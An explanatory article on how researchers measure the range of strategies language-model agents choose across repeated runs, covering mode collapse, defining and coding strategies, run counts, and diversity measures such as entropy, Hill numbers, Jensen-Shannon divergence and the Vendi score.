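# How model size and training affect the range of strategies that language-model agents choose

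## What it means for a model to keep choosing the same strategy

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that learns to predict text, decides what to do next. An agent often faces the same situation more than once, and usually has more than one good way to handle it. Researchers have begun to study how widely an agent's choices vary among these options, and whether they vary less when the model is larger or trained differently.

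Suppose that someone asks an agent, in 100 separate runs, to carry a parcel from the front door to the study. Three routes work equally well, through the hall, the kitchen or the garden. The agent goes through the hall in 95 runs, through the kitchen in three and through the garden in two. Nothing has gone wrong in any single run, and someone would notice the pattern only by comparing the runs.

Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a similar real case in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they had an agent put a spray bottle in a cabinet eight times. It succeeded every time and followed the same route in seven of the eight runs. A second agent, trained from the same starting model but with an added reward for varied routes, also succeeded all eight times and used three routes. They picked this task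 as an illustration, so it shows that the pattern occurs but gives little evidence of how common it is.

A strategy is a course of action that an agent could take towards its goal. Different descriptions of the same course of action count as one strategy, so "go through the hall" and "take the hallway" are the same choice.

### How a language model acts as a planner

Language-model agents usually run in a loop, which *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes step by step. The model receives general instructions and a task, and replies with a structured request to use a tool, such as a calendar search. The program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then takes this longer text as input and either requests another tool or writes a final answer.

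Chance enters at every step. A language model does not produce a single next word. It produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. If s is the situation and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens that the model writes during a run, then

P(run | s) = P(w₁ | s) × P(w₂ | s, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | s, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

If the tools' replies are fixed, the probability of the hall strategy is the sum of the probabilities of every run that goes through the hall. Calculating this for each strategy gives the model's strategy distribution, which is how likely it is to choose each one when given the same situation repeatedly. There are far too many possible runs to calculate these sums directly, so researchers estimate the distribution by running the agent many times and counting how often it chooses each strategy.

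The temperature setting changes these probabilities without changing the model. The model gives every token a score z, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned in training. When T is close to zero, the software picks the top-scoring token almost every time, and when T is above 1, unlikely tokens become more likely. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) points out that temperature adds variety token by token, whereas an agent's actions are whole sequences of tokens. A higher temperature may only change an action's wording, such as from "go through the hall" to "walk down the hall".

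Yagubyan found that agents' final answers varied much more than the sequences of tools they used. Six models each attempted 19 office-style tasks ten times at temperature 1.0. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models. The final answers almost never matched word for word (under 5 per cent overall), but the models averaged only between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences over ten runs of a task. Judging variety from the final text would therefore greatly overstate how much the agents' behaviour varied.

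Choosing the same strategy repeatedly can be a good sign. In Yagubyan's data, the combinations of model and task with the most consistent tool sequences were correct in 90.2 per cent of runs, compared with 61.2 per cent for the less consistent ones. Some of those agents may have kept to one procedure because it was the right one.

### Where the probabilities come from

A developer begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. All the training that follows is post-training, and it comes in a few standard kinds:

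- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers.
- Preference tuning trains it towards answers that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring model to the raters' judgements and then reward the language model for high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
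- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sets tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and rewards the correct ones.

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and most of their training. They differ mainly in size, which is the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Most developers publish only the finished models, but the developers of the open Olmo 3 family also released the intermediate versions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses these releases to follow a 7-billion-parameter model from its base version through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and examines the text it produces at each stage. Without intermediate versions, a comparison between a "base" and a "tuned" model usually combines the effects of several kinds of training.

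### Narrowing, sameness and a changed favourite

The range of a strategy distribution is how widely it spreads, regardless of which strategy it favours. People who say that a model has become "less diverse" or "more homogeneous" may mean any of three things. Invented counts for four models on the parcel errand make these easier to distinguish.

| Runs out of 100 | Hall | Kitchen | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
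| Model A | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Model B | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Model C | 3 | 95 | 2 |
| Model D | 41 | 35 | 24 |

If further training turned model A into model B, that would be within-model narrowing, which means that one model chooses from fewer strategies across repeated runs. If training turned model B into model C, the model's favourite strategy would change but its range would stay the same. Someone who tracked only the hall route would see its share fall from 95 to 3 and might wrongly report a large change in variety.

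Between-model sameness means that different models favour the same strategies. Models A and D choose almost identically, though neither is narrow, while models B and C are both very narrow but almost never agree. Neither narrowing nor sameness is therefore evidence of the other, and "homogenisation" can mean either unless the writer says which.

Published results measure different kinds of repetition. *Align While Search* (2025) describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that searched simulated rooms for objects. Only 21 per cent of its action sequences were distinct, compared with 50 per cent for the paper's proposed method. After SFT on expert demonstrations, an agent repeated the room orders from its training in 84.5 per cent of its searches. These figures describe how much a single model's actions vary. Unlike in the parcel errand, though, the environment changed from run to run,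 so a good searcher would have had reason to vary its actions.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) sorted the actions of five models into moving, scanning, measuring and interacting, and plotted how often each model took each kind of action as a task went on. The models generally gathered information first and moved later, but they differed sharply in how much they gathered. This comparison shows that the models favoured different actions, but it cannot show on its own which model has the wider range. If one agent always scanned first and another always moved first, their profiles would be very different, but neither would vary its first step.

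The best-known evidence that models behave alike concerns text rather than actions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and looked at the 50 most similar answers to each request. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this case. It found that the earlier paper's main example, a reported split of metaphors about time into two clusters, does not hold up. It also objects that the earlier paper compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which is an easy test to pass because any two answers to the same question have something in common. It still found some similarity using a stricter comparison, but leaves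 open whether the "hivemind" is real.

### Why range matters

Range matters most when an agent's first choice might fail. An agent that has to try actions to find out where they lead learns little by repeating one of them. When Gurjar and colleagues had a small model sample among several candidate actions, its result on the text-adventure games of TextWorld rose from 31.43 to 45.5 per cent. Range also matters when an agent makes repeated attempts at a hard problem. If only the kitchen route works and the agent does not learn between attempts, ten runs of model B have a probability of 1 − 0.97¹⁰, about 26 per cent, of including at least one trip through the kitchen. For model A the probability is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, about 99 per cent. Many copies of one model acting at once could all fail together: of 1,000 copies of model B, about 950 would head for the hall and find the same locked door. Fu and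 colleagues tested only single agents, but their results make this worry plausible. When they made some locations unavailable on tasks with known alternative solutions, the agent with the wider range completed 85.4 per cent of tasks, against 77.9 per cent for the ordinary one. On undisturbed tasks it did slightly worse, completing 97.5 per cent against 99.2 per cent.

### The early history of "mode collapse"

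Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few options even though other valid options exist. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator that often produced only a few sorts of picture. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who writes as janus, popularized the term for language models.

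The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal reply every time at temperature 1, often with more than 99 per cent of the probability on a single token. When janus requested a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly and slightly favoured 42, whereas text-davinci-002's strongly favoured 97. Text-davinci-002's ranking of the other numbers also looked unrelated to davinci's.

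Raising the temperature did not undo this. A temperature of 1.4 had little effect, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before any sensible alternatives appeared, so janus argued that the tuning had done something more complicated than lower the temperature. The effect also depended on the prompt. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced a fairly even spread of numbers.

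The original title wrongly attributed mode collapse to RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus reported that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. A commenter relayed OpenAI's statement that it had trained the model with SFT on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored seven out of seven. Earlier tuned models had written most of those outputs, so RLHF could still have had an indirect influence, but nobody in the discussion could show that it had.

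A March 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the same random-number prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and did not find the preference for 97. Across several prompts, the base model was not consistently the most varied. One commenter objected that the reply should not have measured the spread of the next token, and pointed to an anecdote in janus's post about a model that OpenAI had pushed too hard towards positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model could have many likely options for each word and still end every story the same way.

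Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test that compared whole outputs in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts with SFT, then trained that version further with RLHF to produce a second version. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF version's summaries of the same post varied much less, both in their word sequences and in their meaning as scored by a sentence-comparison model. The gap between the versions was much smaller for summaries of different posts. The versions did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, which counts how often outputs contradict or imply one another.

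In their first experiments on general instruction-following, however, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. A follow-up, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), distinguished variety in the next token from variety in finished outputs and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. This may be part of why the earlier argument was so hard to settle. All of this early work concerned what models write. Researchers studying agents must also decide what counts as a different course of action, which Kirk and colleagues did not need to do to compare summaries.

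## Defining the strategies and collecting the choices

Researchers must define what counts as a strategy before they can count the ones an agent uses. That definition, and the conditions under which the agent repeats the task, can greatly change the measured range even for the same model.

### What to count as one choice

The smallest unit of strategy is a single move. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten models play one-round games such as Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves. A model faces the same situation and the same two options in every run of Chicken, so its moves can be compared directly across runs. In a longer task, only the first move can be compared this way, because each move changes the situation for the next.

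In the office tasks, Yagubyan counted a somewhat larger unit, the tool or sequence of tools. Software logs tool use automatically, so nobody has to interpret it. But an agent can use the same tool for different strategies. A calendar search might be a step towards moving a meeting or towards finding someone else to attend it.

An experimenter can also ask for a plan before the agent acts, which takes only one reply per run, or record the whole trajectory, which is everything the agent did from start to finish. The trajectory comes closest to what "strategy" means here, but two long trajectories almost never match exactly. Suppose the parcel agent always goes through the hall and makes ten trivial either-or choices on the way, such as which side of the rug to walk on. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible trajectories. If all are equally likely, 100 runs will produce about 95 different ones, even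 though the agent used the same strategy every time.

Experimenters therefore have to describe trajectories in less detail before comparing them, and the right level of detail depends on the question. If the concern is that many agents will fail together, they can reasonably count two runs as the same strategy when the same obstacle would stop both. A locked hall door would stop the agent whichever side of the rug it takes, so those runs count as one strategy.

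### Menus and open answers

With a closed menu, the experimenter lists the strategies and the model picks one, which makes the choices easy to count. If each option has a one-token label and the model answers immediately, the experimenter can read the strategy distribution from the next-token probabilities. However, the menu limits how many strategies a model can show, and the model may pick an option that it would never have produced unprompted.

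The layout of a menu can also affect a model's choice. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers to personality questionnaires changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. Experimenters can vary the labels and the order from run to run, but this can also distort the measured range. If a model always picks the first option and the hall is always listed first, the model chooses the hall every time and appears to have a very narrow range. If the experimenter rotates the three routes, the same model chooses each about a third of the time and appears to have the widest possible range. Experimenters can avoid this problem by recording the position of each choice and calculating the range separately for each order.

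When answers are open-ended, the model can describe or carry out any strategy, and coders sort the results into categories afterwards. This allows unexpected strategies to appear, but the measured range depends partly on the coders. It grows if they split one strategy into two categories and shrinks if they group different strategies under "other". Random coding mistakes tend to make a model that mostly uses one strategy look more varied, because they move some of those runs into other categories.

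Two people should therefore code the same sample independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when one strategy dominates. Suppose that each coder labels 90 of 100 runs "hall" and ten "other", and that they agree on 90 runs. Coders who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

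A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, each coder marked ten runs "other", but they agree on only five of them. The runs marked "other" are the evidence for whether the model has a second strategy.

### An example: labelling 947,383 agent steps

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces Act-ONOMY, a set of labels for what agents do. The team built it from 565 sentences in which researchers had described agents' behaviour. They started with categories from an existing theory of language agents, used a language model to suggest where each sentence fitted, and had six people review the suggestions. The final version has 10 groups, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories.

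| Group | What the agent is doing |
|---|---|
| Grounding | Exchanging information with users, tools, other agents or its environment |
| Retrieval | Looking up information in documents, databases or the web |
| Reasoning | Working on information that it already has |
| Planning | Working out what to do next |
| Evaluating | Judging quality or correctness |
| Deciding | Committing to one option |
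| Executing | Carrying out an action |
| Reflecting | Examining its own earlier behaviour |
| Learning | Updating its knowledge or methods in a way that outlasts the task |
| Memory | Storing, updating or discarding notes |

Zhao and colleagues applied these labels to 947,383 steps from 27,803 recorded runs by 80 models. A step is one model output, including any reasoning and tool requests. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B assigned the labels. It received each step along with the eight before it, picked out up to three short quotations, and gave each one a group and then a sub-action. For instance, if an agent wrote "the test still fails, so I'll check the parser next" and opened a file, the step might receive the labels evaluating, planning and retrieval.

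The coding was much less reliable on real agent steps than in the original tests of Act-ONOMY. There, Gao and colleagues had two people code 20 new sentences from research papers, and kappa was 0.87 for groups and 0.72 for sub-actions. When Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B with a human coder on 56 agent steps, kappa was only 0.30 across all the groups. The human found memory in 13 steps and the model in none, while the model found planning in 22 steps and the human in 11. They agreed on evaluating slightly less often than chance would predict. These figures are rough because they come from only 56 steps and one human coder, and they don't establish which coder was right. Even so, with agreement this low, a small difference in range between two models could easily be an artefact of the coding.

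Coding errors matter more when they affect some models more than others, which is likely here because the coder worked from what agents wrote as well as what they did. An agent that announces its plans gives the coder more text to label as planning than a terse agent does, even if the two act identically.

The labels are also too general to identify strategies. Carrying a parcel through the hall and carrying it through the garden both count as "executing". Zhao and colleagues measured how varied the labels were within each run, because they were looking for lasting traits that distinguish models. This doesn't show how much an agent's behavior varies between runs, since an agent could mix many kinds of activity in one run and repeat exactly the same mixture in the next.

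### When agents do not follow their plans

Collecting plans is cheaper than running agents, but an agent may not do what it planned. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three models to choose one of four planning modes and then write a plan:

- predefined: write a fixed plan and follow it;
- sequential: revise the remaining plan after each step;
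- hierarchical: divide the task into subgoals and delegate them;
- search: write several plans, try each one and keep the best result.

The researchers then gave the plan to an ordinary agent that chose one action at a time and could ignore the plan. A program used fixed rules to match the planned steps to the agent's actions. A run passed if every step the program could score appeared in the planned order, even with other actions in between.

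Between 12 and 68 per cent of runs passed, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The paper's abstract gives a narrower range, 22 to 45 per cent, for three of the four sets. Agents kept to longer plans less often. In the ALFWorld household tasks, they kept to 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of plans with six or seven.

Some of these departures may have been sensible. An agent that finds the kitchen door locked should change its plan, and the sequential mode requires the agent to revise its plan. Whatever the reason, the range of declared plans can differ from the range of actions. An agent might name the hall, the kitchen and the garden equally often and still go through the hall every time. Only a record of its actions would reveal that narrowing. Experimenters can prevent this mismatch with software that enforces the chosen mode, as Oota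 and colleagues did in another part of their study.

### Keeping the conditions the same

Repeated runs measure a model's own range only if the prompt, tools, agent software and sampling settings stay the same and the environment returns to the same starting state each time. The prompt should also not favour one strategy. Oota and colleagues found that adding worked examples could improve the models' choice of planning mode, so choices collected with such a prompt partly reflect the examples.

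Agent software controls how much of the conversation the model receives and when a run must stop, and it may also prompt the model to try something else. Gao and colleagues labelled 100 runs from each of two programs that fix software faults, SWE-Agent and HyperAgent. Executing made up 29.5 per cent of the labels for SWE-Agent and 17.3 per cent for HyperAgent. The two samples contained different faults, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

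Zhao and colleagues used existing records from 50 kinds of agent software, so they could not standardise the software. They estimated the average effect of each type of task and each program on every feature they measured, and subtracted it. This can make averages comparable, but it cannot restore the range of strategies lost when a program pushes every model onto the same path. The researchers also balanced successful and failed runs where they could. That suited their purpose, but it would distort an estimate of how often models choose each strategy. If trips through the garden usually fail, for example, a balanced sample would overstate how often models take that route.

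Besides temperature, a sampling setting called "top-p" also affects which choices a model makes. Mammadli and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. With that top-p, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and discards the rest. If a model chooses its route with a single token and gives the hall a probability of 0.95, it will never choose the kitchen or the garden. Two of the models in the study never dared in Chicken, but if a single token decided the move, they could have given daring a probability of up to 10 per cent.

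### How many runs

A small sample easily misses rare strategies. A strategy that a model chooses 2 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance of never appearing in ten runs (0.98¹⁰), a 13 per cent chance in 100 and a 5 per cent chance in 150. Small samples also give imprecise estimates of how often a model chooses common strategies. When a strategy's true share is near one half, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 30 runs and 10 points with 100.

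Comparing models raises the further question of how large a difference the study can detect, which researchers answer with a power analysis. Mammadli and colleagues used this formula for two models, A and B, that each play K runs against each of M shared opponents:

δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / M].

δ is the smallest difference in average score that the study can reliably detect. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score varies from run to run, and ω² measures how much the gap between the models varies from opponent to opponent. The factor 2.8 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Increasing K shrinks the run-to-run terms but leaves ω² unchanged, so extra runs eventually stop helping. At that point it is better to add opponents or, in other kinds of study, situations.

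The researchers applied this to all 45 pairs of models in five games. The share of pairs with a detectable difference levelled off near 150 runs, and some games showed no detectable differences even with 300. In question-answering tests, by contrast, they note that about five repetitions make the estimates much steadier.

In Cournot Duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, 20 runs were enough to identify the same winner as the full 300 runs for 95 per cent of pairs. Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget among battlefields, required 200 runs because nearly all the models divided the budget evenly and so scored almost the same.

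A study of range cannot simply adopt the figure of 150, because Mammadli and colleagues compared average scores, which don't distinguish between strategies that earn the same score. An experimenter can still use their approach by running a pilot, calculating each model's range from random subsets of different sizes, and finding the size at which the ranking of the models stops changing.

### A comparison with enough runs but unequal conditions

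Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, collected 100 runs from each of four models on the same multi-stage computer task with the same prompt, but could not compare all four. Erdem recorded the stage of each step and divided the number of different stage sequences by the number of runs to get a "diversity ratio". A ratio of 1 means that no two runs had the same sequence.

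| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | qwen2.5-coder 14B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity ratio | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Runs cut short by server errors | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversation kept | Opening and last 10 messages | Opening and last 10 messages | All | Opening and last 10 messages |
| Average steps per run | 11.4 | 16.2 | 11.8 | 24.0 |

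Judging by the ratios alone, Claude seems to have the narrowest range. But Erdem's program did not send a temperature with its requests to Anthropic, so the service used its default of 1.0, which would tend to raise Claude's ratio. The server errors would tend to lower it, because 32 of the interrupted runs stopped after about three steps and left almost identical records. An early draft reported these errors as the model refusing to continue, but Erdem corrected this after checking the logs.

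Removing the interrupted runs would not make Claude's ratio comparable with the others, because the ratio tends to fall as runs accumulate and sequences begin to repeat. If those 32 runs contributed just one sequence, the other 68 contributed 27, a ratio of about 0.40. Erdem describes 0.28 as an upper limit on what Claude would have scored at a temperature of 0.3, but this ignores the fact that the interrupted runs lowered it. The paper rightly excludes Claude from its comparison of diversity.

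The other three models had the same temperature setting, but other conditions differed. GPT-4o-mini's runs were about twice as long as qwen's, so their sequences had more chances to differ. To check whether the 25-step limit had inflated GPT-4o-mini's ratio, Erdem looked only at its 56 successful runs and found that each had a different sequence. But 49 of those runs had also reached the limit, so their variety could still be due to their length. Length cannot explain every difference, since qwen's runs were shorter than Gemini's but more varied. However, qwen received the whole conversation and Gemini did not. In most stages, the software also told agents to move on after three steps in a row, so some changes of stage were not the models' own choices.

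### A checklist for collecting choices

1. Define the unit, and the rule for treating two runs as the same strategy, before looking at any results.
2. For a menu, vary the labels and order and record the position of each choice. For open answers, have two people code real runs from every model, and report kappa.
3. If the data are declared plans, compare a sample of them with what the agents did.
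4. Save the exact request sent to each model, and check the temperature, top-p, conversation history and step limit.
5. Reset the environment before each run. Repeat runs that fail because of server errors, but keep those in which the model itself fails.
6. Use a pilot to choose the number of runs, and collect the same number from every model.
7. Read some complete trajectories from each category, including the rare ones, before calculating the range.

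## Computing how wide the range of choices is

Collecting the choices leaves the experimenter with a count for each strategy. Several formulas turn such counts into a single figure for range, and they can disagree about which of two models has the wider one. An invented example shows why. Give the house in the parcel errand a fourth route, through the cellar, and let a small model S and a large model L choose with these probabilities:

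| | Hall | Kitchen | Garden | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model L | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The crudest measure is the number of strategies each model uses, which is four for S and three for L. It gives a strategy that L uses once in 20 runs the same weight as L's most common one, and it tends to grow with more runs. The share of runs that use the model's most common strategy, 40 per cent for S and 85 per cent for L, avoids both problems but does not show how the remaining runs are divided among the other strategies.

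### Entropy and the effective number of strategies

Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −Σ p ln p.

Entropy is the average over runs of −ln p, which is small for a common strategy and large for a rare one. For model S it is 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 1.28 nats, and for model L it is 0.52 nats. Entropy is zero when a model always makes the same choice and reaches its maximum, ln K, when the model chooses K strategies equally often. With four strategies the maximum is 1.39 nats, so S is close to it. Papers that use base-2 logarithms report entropy in bits. One bit is 0.69 nats, so S has an entropy of 1.85 bits, and figures from two papers can be compared directly only if they use the same unit.

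The gap of 0.76 nats is easier to interpret if we take the exponential of each entropy, which gives the number of equally likely strategies that would have the same entropy. This number is 3.6 for S and 1.7 for L. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, trace this "effective number" to ecology, where it measures how many species a habitat effectively contains. They note that it makes ratios meaningful. A model that goes from two equally likely strategies to four doubles its effective number, so S can be said to have about twice the range of L.

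Another measure is the sum of the squared probabilities. This is the probability that two independent runs use the same strategy, which is 0.30 for S and 0.735 for L. Its inverse is also an effective number of strategies, 3.3 for S and 1.4 for L.

Ecologists group all these measures as Hill numbers, which *Succession of Ephemeral Secondary Forests and Their Limited Role* uses to compare patches of regrowing forest. The plain count is the Hill number of order 0, the exponential of entropy is order 1, and the inverse of the summed squares is order 2. Higher orders give less weight to rare strategies.

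The order of the diversity measure can determine which model appears to have the wider range. Suppose that one model takes the hall in 80 per cent of runs and each of 20 unusual routes in 1 per cent, while another splits its runs evenly between hall and kitchen. The first model has the wider range by the exponential of entropy (3.0 against 2.0) but the narrower one by the inverse of the summed squares (1.6 against 2.0). Both results are valid. If the hall door is locked, the first model will fail in most runs, but over many attempts it will try far more routes than the second. Reporting both figures leaves experimenters less room to choose the convenient one.

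None of these measures depends on which strategy is the favourite or on whether it works.

### Separating narrowing from sameness

Pooling two models' choices can reveal how much of the overall variety comes from within each model and how much from differences between them. With equal weight on S and L, the pooled probabilities are 0.625, 0.20, 0.125 and 0.05, and their entropy is 1.03 nats. It splits exactly into two parts:

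pooled entropy (1.03) = average within-model entropy (0.90) + Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.13).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the models' distributions lie from their average. If p and q are the two distributions and m = (p + q)/2, it is

JSD = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m).

Expanding the logarithms shows why the split is exact. The terms in ln p and ln q add up to minus the average within-model entropy, and the terms in ln m add up to the pooled entropy, so JSD is the pooled entropy minus the average within-model entropy. It is zero when the models choose each strategy with the same probability. Two models reach the maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats (1 bit), when they have no strategy in common.

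The four models in the first section's parcel example show why both parts are necessary:

| Pair | Pooled entropy | Average within-model entropy | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and L | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| A and D (both wide, almost identical) | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| B and C (both narrow, different favourites) | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

The middle column falls when individual models choose from a narrower range of strategies, and the last column falls when the models' choices are more alike. The pooled figures alone make A and D look slightly more varied than S and L, and don't show that A and D are interchangeable. The same split works for more than two models, with a maximum divergence of ln M for M equally weighted models.

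The divergence can be above zero even when two models have the same most common choice. For S and L, that choice is the hall, and they differ only because L chooses it more often. Each model's most common choice is therefore worth reporting alongside the divergence.

Pooled entropy can also be split into variation within situations and variation between them. Suppose an agent always takes the hall on dry days and the garden on wet ones, and half the days are wet. The entropy pooled over all days is 0.69 nats, all of it from the difference between situations, because the agent never varies its choice when the situation repeats. To measure narrowing, an experimenter should calculate the entropy for each situation and then average the results.

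### Sequences of actions

An agent that makes many decisions has a strategy distribution at each one. The most direct summary is average action entropy, the mean entropy of the agent's next action across a chosen set of situations. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) calculated this for four variants of tic-tac-toe in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, sampling eight moves from each model in each of 200 board positions per game. Every model faced the same positions, so the comparison could not be affected by models reaching different positions in their own games. However, the average may include many positions that a model would rarely or never reach in play.

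Trajectory entropy covers whole runs. It is the entropy of the distribution over complete sequences of actions, and in a deterministic game it equals the sum of the action entropies along the way:

H(trajectory) = Σₜ Σₛ μₜ(s) × H(action | s),

where μₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. The state must include everything that affects the next choice, which for an agent that receives its full history means the history too.

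The weights μₜ(s) make trajectory entropy depend on where an agent goes as well as how it chooses. Suppose that the hall leads to two staircases, that S and L each choose between them with equal probability, and that the other routes have no further choices. The choice of staircase adds 0.69 nats whenever an agent reaches it. S reaches it in 40 per cent of runs, so its trajectory entropy is 1.28 + 0.4 × 0.69 = 1.56 nats. L reaches it in 85 per cent of runs, so its trajectory entropy is 0.52 + 0.85 × 0.69 = 1.11 nats. The gap between the models shrinks from 0.76 to 0.45 nats, even though both choose between the staircases in the same way.

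In a game, the sum also includes the opponent's moves. An opponent that chooses at random among five squares adds ln 5 = 1.61 nats at that turn, however predictably the model plays, and the opponent's choices determine which positions the model faces next. Sha and colleagues therefore describe trajectory entropy as a property of the pairing of model and opponent, and had all their language models play against the same four programs. Longer runs can also raise trajectory entropy, because they add terms to the sum. In Sha and colleagues' experiments, SFT tended to lower both measures.

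"Action entropy" has another meaning in some papers. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) calculates it from the mix of action types in an agent's records. In one test, an agent that planned study courses followed the same five steps in every run. Its action entropy was 2.32 bits, the maximum for five types of action, while its trajectory entropy was zero. Like Zhao and colleagues' label counts, this kind of action entropy measures variety within a run, not between runs. Versions of the agent built with two software frameworks also had identical entropies, because Arigbabu recorded both with the same list of planning steps.

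### Open-ended answers

When agents describe their plans in free text, researchers often measure how different the texts are instead of labeling the strategies. A common method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings (the cosine of the angle between them) is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Karouzos and colleagues compute the mean embedding distance as 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of outputs.

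The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, uses the same similarities but gives an effective number of dissimilar outputs. For n outputs, it works as follows:

1. Put the similarity of every pair in an n × n table, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n.
2. Calculate the table's eigenvalues, n numbers that add up to 1. If the outputs form separate groups, with identical texts inside each group and unrelated texts in different groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares.
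3. Calculate the entropy of the eigenvalues and take its exponential.

In that ideal case, the new measures reduce to the earlier ones. The mean distance is the probability that two runs differ, and the Vendi score is the exponential of the strategy entropy. Real plans for the same errand share most of their content, however, so their embeddings are similar even when their routes differ. If any two routes had a similarity of 0.8, the results would be much lower:

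| | Model S | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance, routes unrelated | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Mean distance, similarity 0.8 between routes | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Vendi score, routes unrelated | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Vendi score, similarity 0.8 between routes | 1.7 | 1.3 |

A Vendi score of 1.7 does not mean that a model uses fewer than two strategies. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same embedding model and the same kind of task. Karouzos and colleagues point out that agreement between two measures is not independent confirmation when both use the same similarities.

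Mean distance and the Vendi score can still disagree. Mean distance has a ceiling, so it rises little once there are many strategies. With two, four and eight equally likely, unrelated strategies, it is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8. *Measuring Diversity* (2024) also shows that mean distance can be highest for a set that contains duplicates. Suppose that plans differ only in how much of a job the agent delegates, from 0 to 1. Two runs at 0 and two at 1 have a mean distance of 0.67, whereas runs at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 have a mean distance of 0.56, despite including twice as many distinct plans. The Vendi score, much like the Hill numbers, has variants for different purposes. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends a low order (0.1 to 0.5) for detecting rare items and an infinite order for detecting duplicates.

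Counts of distinct word sequences measure wording. The version that Karouzos and colleagues use, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, counts the different sequences of one to five tokens in a set of outputs and divides by the number expected from random draws of the same length. Such counts can rank models in the opposite order from their strategies. Compare two sets of plans:

- "go through the hall", "walk down the corridor", "cross the entrance way";
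- "go through the hall", "go through the kitchen", "go through the garden".

If all three plans in the first set describe the same route, that set has one strategy but ten different words out of 12. The second set has three strategies and only six different words. Karouzos and colleagues found a less clear-cut mismatch between wording and meaning in Olmo 3, whose wording stayed varied after training while its range of meanings narrowed.

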